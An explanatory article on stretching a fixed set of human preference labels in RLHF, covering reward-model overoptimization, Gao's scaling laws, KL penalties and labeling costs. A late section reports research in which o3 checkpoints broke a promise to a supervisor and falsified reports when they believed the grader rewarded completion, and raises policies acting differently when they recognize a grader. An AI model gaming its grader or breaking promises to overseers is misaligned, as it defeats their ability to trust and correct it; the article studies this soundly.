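# Getting more from a fixed set of human preference labels: KL penalties, reward-model ensembles and active querying

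## Why a fixed set of human comparisons stops being enough

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. It suits tasks such as summarizing an article or giving advice, where nobody can write down a formula for a good answer but most people can say which of two answers they prefer. Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so developers collect a limited number, fit a second model to predict them, and use its predictions to grade the language model's answers during training. This works well for a while, but if training goes on long enough, the predicted grades keep rising while people like the answers less. Developers have three main ways to postpone this decline or get more from each judgment: a penalty that keeps the language model near its starting point, estimates of how uncertain the predicted grades are, and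 rules for choosing which answers people should judge.

### From comparisons to scores

A comparison, or label, is one person's judgment of which of two responses to a prompt is better. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, gives an example from the public dataset PRISM. The prompt is a question about who the president of South Africa is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and advised checking a recent source, and the labeler preferred that response. The label records only the choice, not whether correctness, detail or tone decided it.

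A reward model turns many such choices into a score for any response. Developers usually start from a pretrained language model and replace its last layer, which predicts the next word, with one that outputs a single number. Write r(y) for the score of a response y to some prompt. The Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for ranking items by paired contests, links the scores to the choices:

P(a labeler prefers y to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

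Suppose one response scores 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5 and σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the reward model predicts that about 82 of 100 labelers would choose the first response. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same prediction. Liu and colleagues point out that comparisons provide information only about differences in reward, so a single score has no meaning on its own.

Training adjusts the reward model to give high probability to the labelers' choices. The loss for each comparison is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the labeler's choice. In the example, the loss is 0.20 if the labeler chose the first response and 1.70 if the labeler chose the second, so labels that contradict the model change it most.

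### Training against the scores

The language model being trained is called the policy because it defines a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. It starts as a copy of the reference policy, usually a model already trained on written examples to follow instructions. In reinforcement learning, the policy generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm such as proximal policy optimization (PPO) raises the probability of those that scored better than expected. This process repeats with the updated policy. Best-of-n is a simpler method that leaves the model unchanged. It draws n responses to a prompt and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

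Both procedures produce responses that the reference policy would seldom have given. The usual measure of how far they have moved is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. For a policy π and a reference policy π_ref, it is the average of

log π(y) − log π_ref(y)

over responses y drawn from π. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If the reference policy chooses between two responses with equal probability and the trained policy favors one of them 90% to 10%, the divergence is 0.37 nats. It is zero when the two distributions are identical, and it becomes large when the policy often writes things that the reference policy would almost never write. Most RLHF systems subtract the divergence from the reward after multiplying it by a coefficient, the KL weight λ, so that the policy has to earn any departure from its starting point. For best-of-n the divergence follows from n alone, by the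 formula log n − (n − 1)/n. It comes to about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

### How far the labels go at first

Reward models save a great deal of human work. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted reward models to about 90,000 comparisons, with a larger reward model standing in for the human labelers, and used the fitted models' scores for best-of-n with n as high as 60,000. With n that high, seventeen prompts produce a million scored responses that no person reads. Reinforcement learning also needs many scores. In *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama used 300,000 samples in each of their longer runs.

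The first set of labels can be fairly small. *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022) summarizes the early results. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues needed only 5,000 comparisons to teach a model to continue text in a given style, and people preferred its continuations to the original model's 88% of the time. Stiennon and colleagues later used fewer than 100,000 comparisons to train a model whose summaries outperformed human-written ones. But collecting many comparisons did not guarantee a good model. Ziegler's group also collected 60,000 comparisons of summaries, and the resulting model just copied the opening sentences of each article. The group attributed this to hurried labelers preferring copies because they were quick to check for accuracy.

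### Why the scores turn into guesses

The labelers compared responses from the reference policy, and training moves the policy away from those responses. This causes a distribution shift, which is a mismatch between the data a model learned from and the data it is used on. In RLHF the shift is intended, since a policy that kept writing the same responses would not improve.

Ackermann and colleagues show why even a very large stock of labels generally does not solve this problem. With unlimited comparisons between responses from the reference policy, the reward model would fit human preferences on those responses as well as its architecture allows. No reward model reproduces human judgment exactly, so this fit is a compromise, and it is most accurate on responses like those in the data. After one update, the policy writes slightly different responses, for which a different compromise would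 be better. More labels from the reference policy do not close that gap. They illustrate this with a toy problem in which a "response" is a point in a square, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a tiny neural network. The network ranked points accurately near the start but less accurately as the policy moved, and the true reward rose at first and then fell.

One repair that needs no new labels gives more weight to old comparisons whose responses the current policy is more likely to write, and measures the KL penalty against a recent policy instead of the original one. In a test on a 1-billion-parameter model that summarized Reddit posts, this method raised the share of summaries that beat the reference summaries from 62.9% with ordinary PPO to 73.6%. An 8-billion-parameter reward model served as both simulated labeler and judge. In a smaller test with one random seed,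 changing only the KL penalty raised the share from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. About two thirds of the gain in that test therefore came without reweighting the labels, which makes the results weaker evidence for the distribution-shift diagnosis than the overall gain suggests.

Optimization selects for high scores, and therefore for errors that raise scores. This makes drift more damaging than it would be if the errors fell evenly in both directions. Gao and colleagues work through the simplest case, where a score is the true quality plus independent noise. If both follow normal distributions with the same variance, a response that scores 2 points above average is expected to be only 1 point better than average. Noise of this kind shrinks the gains from optimization but cannot reverse them. Quality did eventually fall in their experiments, so the errors there must have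 been of a more harmful kind.

That stage is called overoptimization. The proxy reward, the score that training pushes up, keeps rising while the gold reward, the score from whatever standard an experiment takes as the truth, falls. In bad cases the policy writes high-scoring gibberish. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes milder forms, such as long and confident answers that help the user no more than short ones.

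In *Llama 2* (2023), its report on the chat models of that name, Meta warned that a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on responses from a newer policy. The team therefore collected new comparisons, using the latest models, before each new round of tuning. The collection grew to 1,418,091.

Some rewards remain reliable despite drift. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026), a 1.7-billion-parameter model trained for 100 steps against an AI judge, and the average reward stayed between 0.04 and 0.06 below the model's true accuracy throughout. However, the tasks had an answer key, so correctness did not depend on anyone's taste, and each run covered 25,600 samples, less than a tenth of the number in the longest runs by Ackermann and colleagues. It is unclear how far the result applies to human preferences.

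### What new labels cost

The direct remedy is to keep asking people to compare the current policy's responses, as Meta did. Gleave and Irving estimated in 2022 that 100,000 comparisons would take one person over four years of full-time work, assuming five minutes per comparison and 40 hours a week for 52 weeks a year. At that rate, Meta's collection would take about 57 years.

Five minutes per comparison is a reasonable middle value, but the time depends heavily on the task. Evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) took just under a minute for a plain judgment. At that pace, 100,000 comparisons would take one person about nine months of work. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), annotators had to read a deliberately difficult query and two long responses, and a simple ranking took 419 seconds on average. The same number of comparisons would then take one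 person more than five and a half years.

Prices vary just as much. Lambert puts a human label at $1 to more than $10 as of 2026, and a small contract with a data vendor at roughly $500,000. Labels for *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) cost an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 per pair, but the project's annotators, fewer than 20 people, produced only 2,000 to 3,000 a week. At that rate, 100,000 labels take 33 to 50 weeks. For a developer who wants labels on the current policy, that delay may matter more than the price.

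An AI model can label comparisons for far less money than people can. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*, put the cost of an AI-labeled pair at one to two cents, against an estimated $1.30 to $1.55 for a human-labeled one. They trained models of 7 to 8 billion parameters directly on the comparisons, without a separate reward model. At every matched budget, up to $1,000, the AI-labeled data did as well as the human data or better. Human data overtook it only on helpfulness, for two of three models, after a budget of $13,000. These results strongly favor AI labels when money is short. But another AI model judged the outcomes, and two of the researchers checked that judge by labeling only 50 comparisons per task. Lambert, who recommends AI feedback to beginners, reports that it has not completely replaced human data and that companies regard their human data as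 a major advantage. His rule of thumb is that human labels have more noise and AI labels more bias. Noise averages out over many labels, but a policy can learn to exploit a consistent bias.

### Which doubts a new label can settle

If labels are this expensive, it matters how much the model learns from each one. Gleave and Irving distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from a lack of knowledge, and more data would reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the labels, for instance because people disagree, and more labels would not remove it.

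Annotators often disagree. The two annotators in the study by Banerjee and colleagues agreed on 80% of the helpfulness pairs but only 60% of the summarization pairs, when random choices would agree on about half. Meta's helpfulness reward model showed the same pattern, matching the labelers on 80.7% of pairs where they found one response significantly better and 54.7% of pairs where they saw a negligible difference or were unsure. Much of the disagreement in the second group probably comes from close calls that more labels would not settle.

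A single reward model does not separate the two kinds of uncertainty. When it gives a probability of 0.5, people may be split on the pair, or the training data may contain nothing similar. Policy drift adds epistemic uncertainty because the policy starts producing responses that no labeler has compared. The model can also be wrong about these responses while giving a probability far from 0.5, and the score alone does not show the error.

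### Two separate goals

Gleave and Irving name two goals that better uncertainty estimates could serve. The first is to delay overoptimization with the existing labels, by making the policy avoid responses whose scores are uncertain. The KL penalty is a cruder way to do this, with distance from the reference policy as a proxy for uncertainty. The second is to need fewer labels, by asking people to judge the comparisons that would improve the reward model most. Christiano and colleagues had tested this idea in 2017 on simulated robots and video games.

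A method can achieve one goal without achieving the other. A KL penalty adds no information about what people want, so it can keep the policy away from good responses as well as bad ones. Well-chosen comparisons between the reference policy's responses may produce an accurate reward model with fewer labels, but once training begins, the policy's responses will still shift away from those the reward model was trained on. The test for the first goal is how high the gold reward climbs before it falls, and the test for the second is how many labels a method needs to match a stated baseline.

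Someone with a limited number of labels first needs to measure how much training they can support, then set the KL penalty, find the errors it misses, and estimate reward uncertainty with several reward models or a method that needs less compute. The next steps are to choose which comparisons to send to people, check how much such selection has saved in practice, and decide when to collect more labels.

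## Measuring how far a reward model can be optimized

To find out how much training a stock of labels can support, a developer needs a second standard of quality that plays no part in the training. It can be a group of people who will compare the policy's responses, or a stronger reward model that stands in for them. The procedure is as follows:

1. Fit the proxy reward model to its share of the labels.
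2. Optimize against the proxy in steps, saving a snapshot of the policy at each one. For best-of-n, raise n instead.
3. Generate responses to the same prompts at every step, and score them with both the proxy and the gold standard.
4. Plot both scores against the distance from the reference policy.

Overoptimization begins at the peak of the gold curve. Training should stop at the distance where the curve peaks, and the height of the peak is the highest gold score that optimizing against this reward model can reach.

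### With people as the gold standard

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) ran this test with human judges. They fitted a 1.3-billion-parameter reward model to about 47,000 comparisons of summaries of Reddit posts. They trained policies against it using PPO with a range of KL weights, and asked labelers to compare each policy's summaries with human-written ones. The KL weight had a large effect on how far a policy moved from its reference policy. One policy trained with a weight of 0.10 ended 3.8 nats away, while another trained with a weight of 0.05 ended 19 nats away.

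Light optimization against the reward model improved the summaries. With further optimization, people liked them less than the reward model predicted, and eventually its predictions were negatively correlated with human preferences. One policy reached a KL divergence of 250 nats. Given a post by a 28-year-old who wanted to learn gymnastics, it produced a summary that began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby citing logistics reasons". Its other summaries repeated the same phrases and misspellings. The group's final 1.3-billion-parameter policy, trained against a later reward model, stopped at 18 nats, and labelers preferred its summaries to the human-written ones 61% of the time.

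Having people judge snapshots of the policy is the most trustworthy version of the test, but it uses up labels. When a policy wins about half its comparisons, estimating its win rate with a standard error of 2.5 percentage points takes 400 comparisons, and a standard error of 1 point takes 2,500. A curve with ten snapshots therefore needs 4,000 labels at the lower precision or 25,000 at the higher one. Someone with 10,000 labels in total can spare enough to test only a few snapshots this way.

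A cheaper check is to measure how often the reward model agrees with people on pairs of the current policy's own responses, and to compare that with how often people agree with each other. In Stiennon and colleagues' summarization experiments, a 6.7-billion-parameter reward model agreed with labelers on about 70% of pairs from the reference policy, while their reward models agreed with labelers on about 62% of pairs from trained policies. Agreement among labelers also fell, from 71% to 60%, so the drop is not clear evidence that the reward model became less reliable. The trained policies' summaries were probably closer in quality, which made the pairs harder to judge for both people and reward models.

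### With a larger model as the gold standard

Gao and colleagues replaced human labelers with a gold model of 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI's InstructGPT project had trained on human comparisons. They used its scores to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10% of these synthetic comparisons for testing and trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. Most of the policies had 1.2 billion parameters. All but one of the reinforcement learning experiments ran without a KL penalty, so the policies were not penalized for moving away from the initial policy.

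To make scores comparable across reward models, the researchers shifted each model's scores so that the initial policy averaged zero, and rescaled the gold scores to a variance of 1. A gold reward of 1 is therefore one standard deviation above the initial policy's average. Because the gold model could easily score any number of responses, the researchers could trace whole curves and fit formulas to them.

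### The two laws and their peaks

The formulas use the square root of the KL divergence, d = √KL. For small changes to a policy, the divergence grows with the square of the change, so d behaves more like an ordinary distance. For best-of-n, the gold reward follows

R = d(α − βd),

and for reinforcement learning it follows

R = d(α − β ln d).

In both formulas, α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how strongly the proxy's errors bring it back down. Both parameters must be fitted separately for each optimizer and reward model.

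Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n law from data with n up to 1,000, then ran an experiment with n up to 60,000, which the law predicted well. The reinforcement learning law is less reliable near the start of optimization, where its slope is infinite. They tried a version with a finite slope there, but it extrapolated much worse.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak lies at d = α/(2β). For reinforcement learning the slope is α − β ln d − β, which is zero when ln d = α/β − 1, or d = exp(α/β − 1). Substituting this into the law gives a gold reward of β times the peak distance.

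If α = 1 and β = 0.5 for reinforcement learning, the gold reward peaks at about 1.36 when d = e ≈ 2.72, a KL divergence of about 7.4 nats. If training continues, the gold reward returns to zero at d ≈ 7.39, or about 55 nats. For best-of-n, α = 1 and β = 0.2 would put the peak at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which corresponds to choosing among about 1,400 responses.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
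| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold reward | d(α − βd) | d(α − β ln d) |
| Distance at the peak | α/(2β) | exp(α/β − 1) |
| Gold reward at the peak | α²/(4β) | β exp(α/β − 1) |
| Share of the peak reward at half that distance | 75% | 85% |
| Share of the peak reward at twice that distance | 0% | 61% |

The last two rows follow from the formulas for any α and β, and they are a reason to stop early. Under the reinforcement learning law, stopping at half the peak distance (a quarter of the nats) gives 85% of the maximum gain, while going to twice the peak distance gives only 61%.

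The position of the peak is also hard to estimate, because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. If β in the example were 0.4 instead of 0.5, the peak would move from 7.4 to about 20 nats. But the curve is flat near its top, so a developer who stopped at 7.4 nats when the true peak was at 20 would still get 91% of the peak reward.

Larger reward models did better. In the reinforcement learning runs, α hardly depended on the proxy's size while β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so gold reward peaked higher and at a larger KL divergence. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from training than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started from a better position, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. This suggests that a developer could look for the peak with a small policy before training a large one, although two sizes are weak evidence for a general rule.

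### How the peak moves with the number of labels

Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. Below about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Random guessing gives a loss of ln 2 ≈ 0.693 per comparison, while reward models trained on 2,000 comparisons reached 0.686 and those trained on 8,000 reached 0.655. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times gave 0.684 and did not improve the gold reward, so extra passes could not replace extra labels. Above about 2,000 comparisons, more data always helped, and it generally helped larger reward models more. But the researchers could not find a formula for how α and β changed with the number of labels.

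In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) found that the peak gold reward grew linearly with √(ln M), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters and their proxies 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, used each for best-of-n with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest gold reward.

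A simple model explains why the growth is so slow. Suppose the true quality of each possible response is an independent draw from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and provide no information about any others. If a fraction p of those responses is relevant to a given prompt, the policy can at best choose the highest-quality of about 2pM candidates. The best of N normal draws beats the average by at most about σ√(2 ln N), so the labels limit the gain to roughly σ√(2 ln(2pM)). Staying within K nats of the reference policy also limits the gain to σ√(2K), and the lower of the two limits applies.

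Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget should grow as ln(pM). Ten times as many labels would then support only about 2.3 more nats of KL. A smaller budget wastes information in the labels, and a larger one risks overoptimization.

For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, and a straight line in ln M explained 99.0%. Curves proportional to √M and M explained only 80.3% and 57.1%. This is strong evidence that returns diminish steeply, but much weaker evidence that they follow √(ln M) rather than ln M. The pattern held when the researchers added noise that flipped a third of the labels.

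The close fit also makes it unlikely that extra labels do little below 2,000 comparisons, since about three of the ten models on the curve had 2,000 or fewer. Gao's threshold may apply only to the models of 2022. However, Aouad's group took 300 comparisons from every prompt, so their smallest dataset covered only two prompts and every increase in labels also added prompts. Collecting more comparisons on the same prompts may bring smaller gains. The group also selected or reweighted existing responses and never trained a policy.

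### Turning a gain into a label saving

Researchers report a method's benefit in many units, such as gold reward, win rate or reward-model accuracy. For someone with a limited number of labels, the most useful common unit is the label saving, which is how many fewer labels the method needs to match a stated baseline's result.

To do the conversion, the developer plots the baseline's peak gold reward at several label counts. The developer then finds the peak that the new method reaches with M labels and reads off the curve the number of labels, M′, that the baseline needs to match it. The fraction of labels saved is 1 − M/M′.

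Suppose the baseline's peak follows the √(ln M) law and, for illustration, rises by 1 for each unit of √(ln M). With 10,000 labels, √(ln M) is 3.03. If a method raises the peak by 0.1, the baseline would need a √(ln M) of 3.13 to match it, or about 18,500 labels, so the method uses 46% fewer labels. With 100,000 labels, the same gain would match a baseline with about 199,000.

Because the curve is so flat, a small gain in reward corresponds to a large reduction in the labels needed, and a small error in measuring the gain causes a large error in that estimate. If the true gain in the first example could be anywhere from 0.07 to 0.13, the baseline would need between 15,400 and 22,400 labels to match it. A claim that a method halves the need for labels may therefore rest on a difference in reward barely larger than the noise.

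Reward-model accuracy is easier to measure than how far the model can be optimized, and might serve as a proxy for it. Stiennon and colleagues found that doubling the number of labels, between 8,000 and 64,000, raised accuracy by about 1.1 percentage points, while doubling the reward model's size raised it by about 1.8. Doubling the model's size therefore improved accuracy about as much as tripling the number of labels would. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that reward models with equal validation loss hold up equally well under optimization, which would justify using accuracy as a proxy.

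In more recent experiments, higher accuracy on a fixed test set did not guarantee a better policy. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained language models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters to judge pairs of stories. Some gave a verdict immediately and others wrote out their reasoning first. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size. But when the judges' verdicts were used to train story-writing policies, the policies trained with immediate judges reached a higher peak score in seven of eight matched settings, as scored by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they learned, so the reasoning itself may not explain this result.

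Their results also show why the whole curve matters. They rated policies on the Elo scale, which chess uses to turn wins and losses into a rating. With policy and judge both at 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with a specially trained reasoning judge peaked at 803 and had fallen to 501 by step 460. The policy trained with a reasoning judge that had no special training peaked lower but stood at 542 at that step. Comparing only the final snapshots would have made the trained judge look useless. Label savings should therefore be calculated from peak gold rewards, or at least from policies stopped by a rule fixed in advance.

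### A gold model is not a person

Gold models agree with people only part of the time. *DualEval* (2026) compared two reward models with human choices on 891 pairs where people had a clear favorite. A public model picked the human favorite in 57% to 71% of pairs, depending on the subject, and a proprietary one in 72% to 88%. The 8-billion-parameter gold model in *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) reached 75.2% on human preference data. Raychev and colleagues report 79% for theirs, but they tested it against preferences inferred from Reddit votes.

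These figures are less alarming given that labelers in Stiennon and colleagues' study agreed with the researchers who had trained them only 77% of the time. On ordinary responses, a good gold model may predict a person's choice about as well as another person would. But optimization produces unusual responses, and nobody checked the gold models on those.

An example from Gao and colleagues shows how wrong a gold score can be. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-ranked answer was "A sponge", which got a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it was a passage about tornadoes, which got −0.34, the kind of drop expected from overoptimization. But with n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which got 0.55, more than the correct answer. Averaging over many prompts smooths out isolated errors like this one, but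 not errors that the gold model makes consistently.

Consistent errors in the gold model distort the measurement most when the proxy shares them. A policy that learns to exploit a shared error will raise both the proxy and gold scores, and the gold curve will peak later and higher than human approval would. Models from the same family, or trained on the same labels, are especially likely to share errors. Gao's gold and proxy models were all versions of GPT-3, and Raychev's were all versions of Qwen3.

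In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), Anthropic's researchers split their human comparisons in half, trained separate reward models on each half, optimized policies against one set of models and evaluated them with the other. They warned that both sets of models might fail in the same way, and considered human comparisons of policy snapshots the rigorous test. The split catches errors specific to one sample of labels, but not a bias that all the labelers share, such as a preference for confident answers.

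Splitting the labels has another drawback for a developer who has few of them, because the proxy learns from only half. A proxy trained on all the labels would probably peak later, which would make the measured stopping point too early. The shared errors have the opposite effect, and the experiment doesn't show which effect is larger. Collecting a few hundred human comparisons on snapshots around the apparent peak would help answer that.

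Researchers can also use human ratings to predict the beginning of the curve before any training. *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings* (Choi, Nam and Lee, 2026) does this with existing responses that several people have rated. It predicts a human-rated gain of Ad + Bd² in the notation used here, the same form as Gao's best-of-n law. A is √2 times the covariance between the proxy score and the human rating, divided by the standard deviation of the proxy score. B captures whether the gain starts to level off. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation with the proxy is 0.5, A is about 0.71, and at 0.1 nats the first term predicts a gain of 0.22 standard deviations.

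The method predicted gains on new items better than simple alternatives such as using A alone. However, Choi and colleagues checked it only up to 0.1 nats, and even best-of-2 sampling reaches 0.19 nats. When they trained a policy and judged it with a reward model, the gain was about half of what ideal reweighting would achieve at the same KL divergence. A developer can therefore use the method as a warning that a reward model is poor from the outset, but not to locate the peak.

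### KL distances depend on the optimizer

The KL divergence at which the gold reward peaks depends on the optimizer, so a KL budget measured with one is not right for another. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n, both to improve the gold reward and to overoptimize. Best-of-n stays close to the initial policy, and its divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each update builds on the one before, and without a KL penalty the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

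Stiennon and colleagues had seen the same thing with human judges. When a PPO policy and a best-of-n policy had the same average proxy reward, people rated them about equally, but the PPO policy was farther from the reference policy. Some of that extra distance probably doesn't improve quality, because a policy can change its wording in ways that increase the divergence without affecting either reward.

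Proxy reward is a better, though imperfect, scale for comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning. In Gao's experiments, reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy reward than best-of-n to reach the same gold reward, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward. Best-of-n is still a convenient way to compare two reward models because it requires no training, but the stopping point for PPO has to be determined from PPO runs.

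### Policies that take the grader into account

Gao and colleagues also warned that their laws might break down for policies that can manipulate the reward model on purpose. The policies they studied were too weak to do this, and found high-scoring errors through trial and selection instead.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) at Apollo Research and OpenAI have since found signs that reinforcement learning can move models in that direction. They studied checkpoints from a capabilities-focused training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. They trained two copies of a checkpoint on separate sets of thousands of invented documents. In one set, the automated grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. In the other, these preferences were reversed. Both copies then faced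 a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish only by breaking the promise.

An early checkpoint broke the promise 40% of the time when it had learned that the grader rewarded completion, and 24% when it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. For a late checkpoint, the rates were 87% and 9%. The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later model's honesty depended far more on what it had learned the grader rewarded. A second test, about falsifying reports, showed a similar change. The increase was weaker and less consistent on some ordinary coding tasks, where the researchers measured only programming style.

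This weakens an assumption behind extrapolating Gao's curves, that a policy finds the proxy's errors only gradually as it drifts from its starting point. A policy that can infer what its grader rewards might exploit an error after a small change in behavior, and the gold reward could then fall well before the predicted peak. This does not show that Gao's laws have failed, because they concern reward models fitted to preferences, whereas the grader in the documents was an automated code checker, and Højmark and colleagues did not measure gold reward against KL divergence.

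The policy might also behave well whenever it recognizes the gold standard as another grader, which would make the gold curve look better than the policy's behavior in ordinary use. For capable models, a curve fitted to early checkpoints is therefore a weak basis for deciding how much longer to train, and later checkpoints need fresh checks on tasks that don't resemble a test.

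## Choosing the strength of the KL penalty

A developer who knows roughly where the gold reward peaks still has to keep the policy from training past that point. Developers usually do this with a KL penalty, whose only setting is its weight, λ.

### What the penalty makes optimal

With the penalty, training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − λ · KL(π‖π_ref),

where the average runs over the policy's own responses to a prompt. (Many papers write β for λ, or 1/η.) The problem has an exact solution. Define

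π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) / Z,

where Z is the sum of π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/λ) over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

r(y) = λ log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + λ log Z.

Putting this in place of r turns the objective into

λ log Z − λ · KL(π‖π*).

The first term is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the best policy.

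Suppose the reference policy gives one of three answers to a prompt. The third answer is rare and bad, but the reward model greatly overrates it.

| | Proxy reward | Gold reward | Reference policy | Optimum at λ = 1 | Optimum at λ = 0.25 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vague answer | 0 | 0 | 60.0% | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Good answer | 1 | 1 | 39.9% | 63.6% | 11.8% |
| Overrated bad answer | 3 | −3 | 0.1% | 1.2% | 87.9% |
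| Average proxy reward | | | 0.40 | 0.67 | 2.75 |
| Average gold reward | | | 0.40 | 0.60 | −2.52 |
| KL divergence (nats) | | | 0 | 0.14 | 5.80 |

For λ = 1, multiplying the three reference probabilities by e⁰, e¹ and e³ gives 0.600, 1.085 and 0.020. Dividing these by their sum, 1.705, gives the percentages in the table. Probability shifts mostly from the vague answer to the good one, and gold reward rises. At λ = 0.25, the factor favoring the bad answer over the good one grows from e² ≈ 7 to e⁸ ≈ 3,000. This outweighs the reference policy's 399-to-1 odds in favor of the good answer, so gold reward collapses.

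The solution depends on the reward r and the KL weight λ only through the ratio r/λ, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ. A KL weight of 0.1 therefore means little unless you know the scale of the rewards.

The thesis *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024) interprets the formula as Bayesian inference, with the reference policy as the prior and exp(r/λ) as the evidence. Without the penalty, the best policy would always give the single highest-scoring response.

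### Where the penalty came from

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty into the training of large language models on human comparisons, following earlier work by Jaques and colleagues on music and dialogue. They trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 and subtracted λ log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) from the reward of each response. Because the log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens (words or pieces of words), developers usually apply the penalty at each token and add the reward model's score at the end (*Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

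Ziegler and colleagues used the penalty for three purposes: to keep the policy's responses varied, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model was valid, and, in their style tasks, to keep the text coherent and on topic by holding the policy near the reference policy. The labelers in those tasks judged only whether a continuation was, say, positive and happy. This probably helps explain why 5,000 comparisons were enough, since the model didn't have to learn to write sensible English from them.

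"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used a fixed KL penalty coefficient, λ, for summarization. It was 0.1 or 0.03, depending on the dataset, with rewards scaled to a variance of 1. But runs with the same λ and different random seeds sometimes ended at very different KL distances, so the style tasks used a target distance of 6 or 10 nats and a controller that adjusted λ. At each step, the controller computes the relative error, (KL − target)/target, limits it to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies λ by 1 + 0.1 times the result. λ therefore rises when the KL distance is above the target and falls when it is below, by at most 2% per step.

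### Gao's experiment

Gao and colleagues tested whether the KL penalty does more than limit distance. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter policies against a reward model of the same size, using several KL weights, and found that the gold reward at a given KL distance was the same for every weight. A stronger penalty only made the gold reward level off sooner, as stopping the run early would have done.

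The penalty raised the proxy reward at a given KL distance, but none of the increase showed up in the gold reward. Gao's measurements do not support Lambert's statement that a higher penalty reduces overoptimization at a given KL distance. However, they come from one setup, and the researchers warned that the result might be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters (training settings such as the learning rate).

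PPO also has a built-in limit on how far each update moves the policy from a recent version of itself, which slows the policy's drift from the reference policy. This limit seemed to cause less overoptimization than the explicit penalty, and Gao and colleagues could not explain why.

If the KL penalty only works like early stopping, it cannot raise the peak performance that a given set of labels supports. It is still useful because a penalized policy tends to settle at some distance from the initial policy. Without the penalty, the policy passes through the best distance and keeps going, so the developer has to stop training at the right moment.

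Other kinds of penalty may work better than a KL penalty. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) compared KL penalties of several strengths with a method that steers the policy away from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. Gold reward stopped rising consistently at fairly short KL distances under the KL penalties, but kept rising at longer distances with the other method. The researchers conclude that KL distance is a poor guide to which responses the reward model can judge.

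### The most that any method can gain

How much reward could a perfect optimizer get out of a given KL distance? Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues (2026), in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, derived the exact answer. Average the rearranged formula for r(y) over responses from π*, do the same over responses from π_ref, and subtract. The log Z terms cancel, leaving

gain = λ · [KL(π*‖π_ref) + KL(π_ref‖π*)].

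No policy at the same distance from the reference policy can gain more proxy reward. In the example with λ = 0.25, the two divergences are 5.80 and 3.61 nats, and λ times their sum is 2.35, the rise in proxy reward from 0.40 to 2.75. If the rewards of the reference policy's responses follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, both divergences equal σ²/(2λ²). The gain at a distance of K nats is then σ√(2K), the same limit Aouad and colleagues used in their work on label counts.

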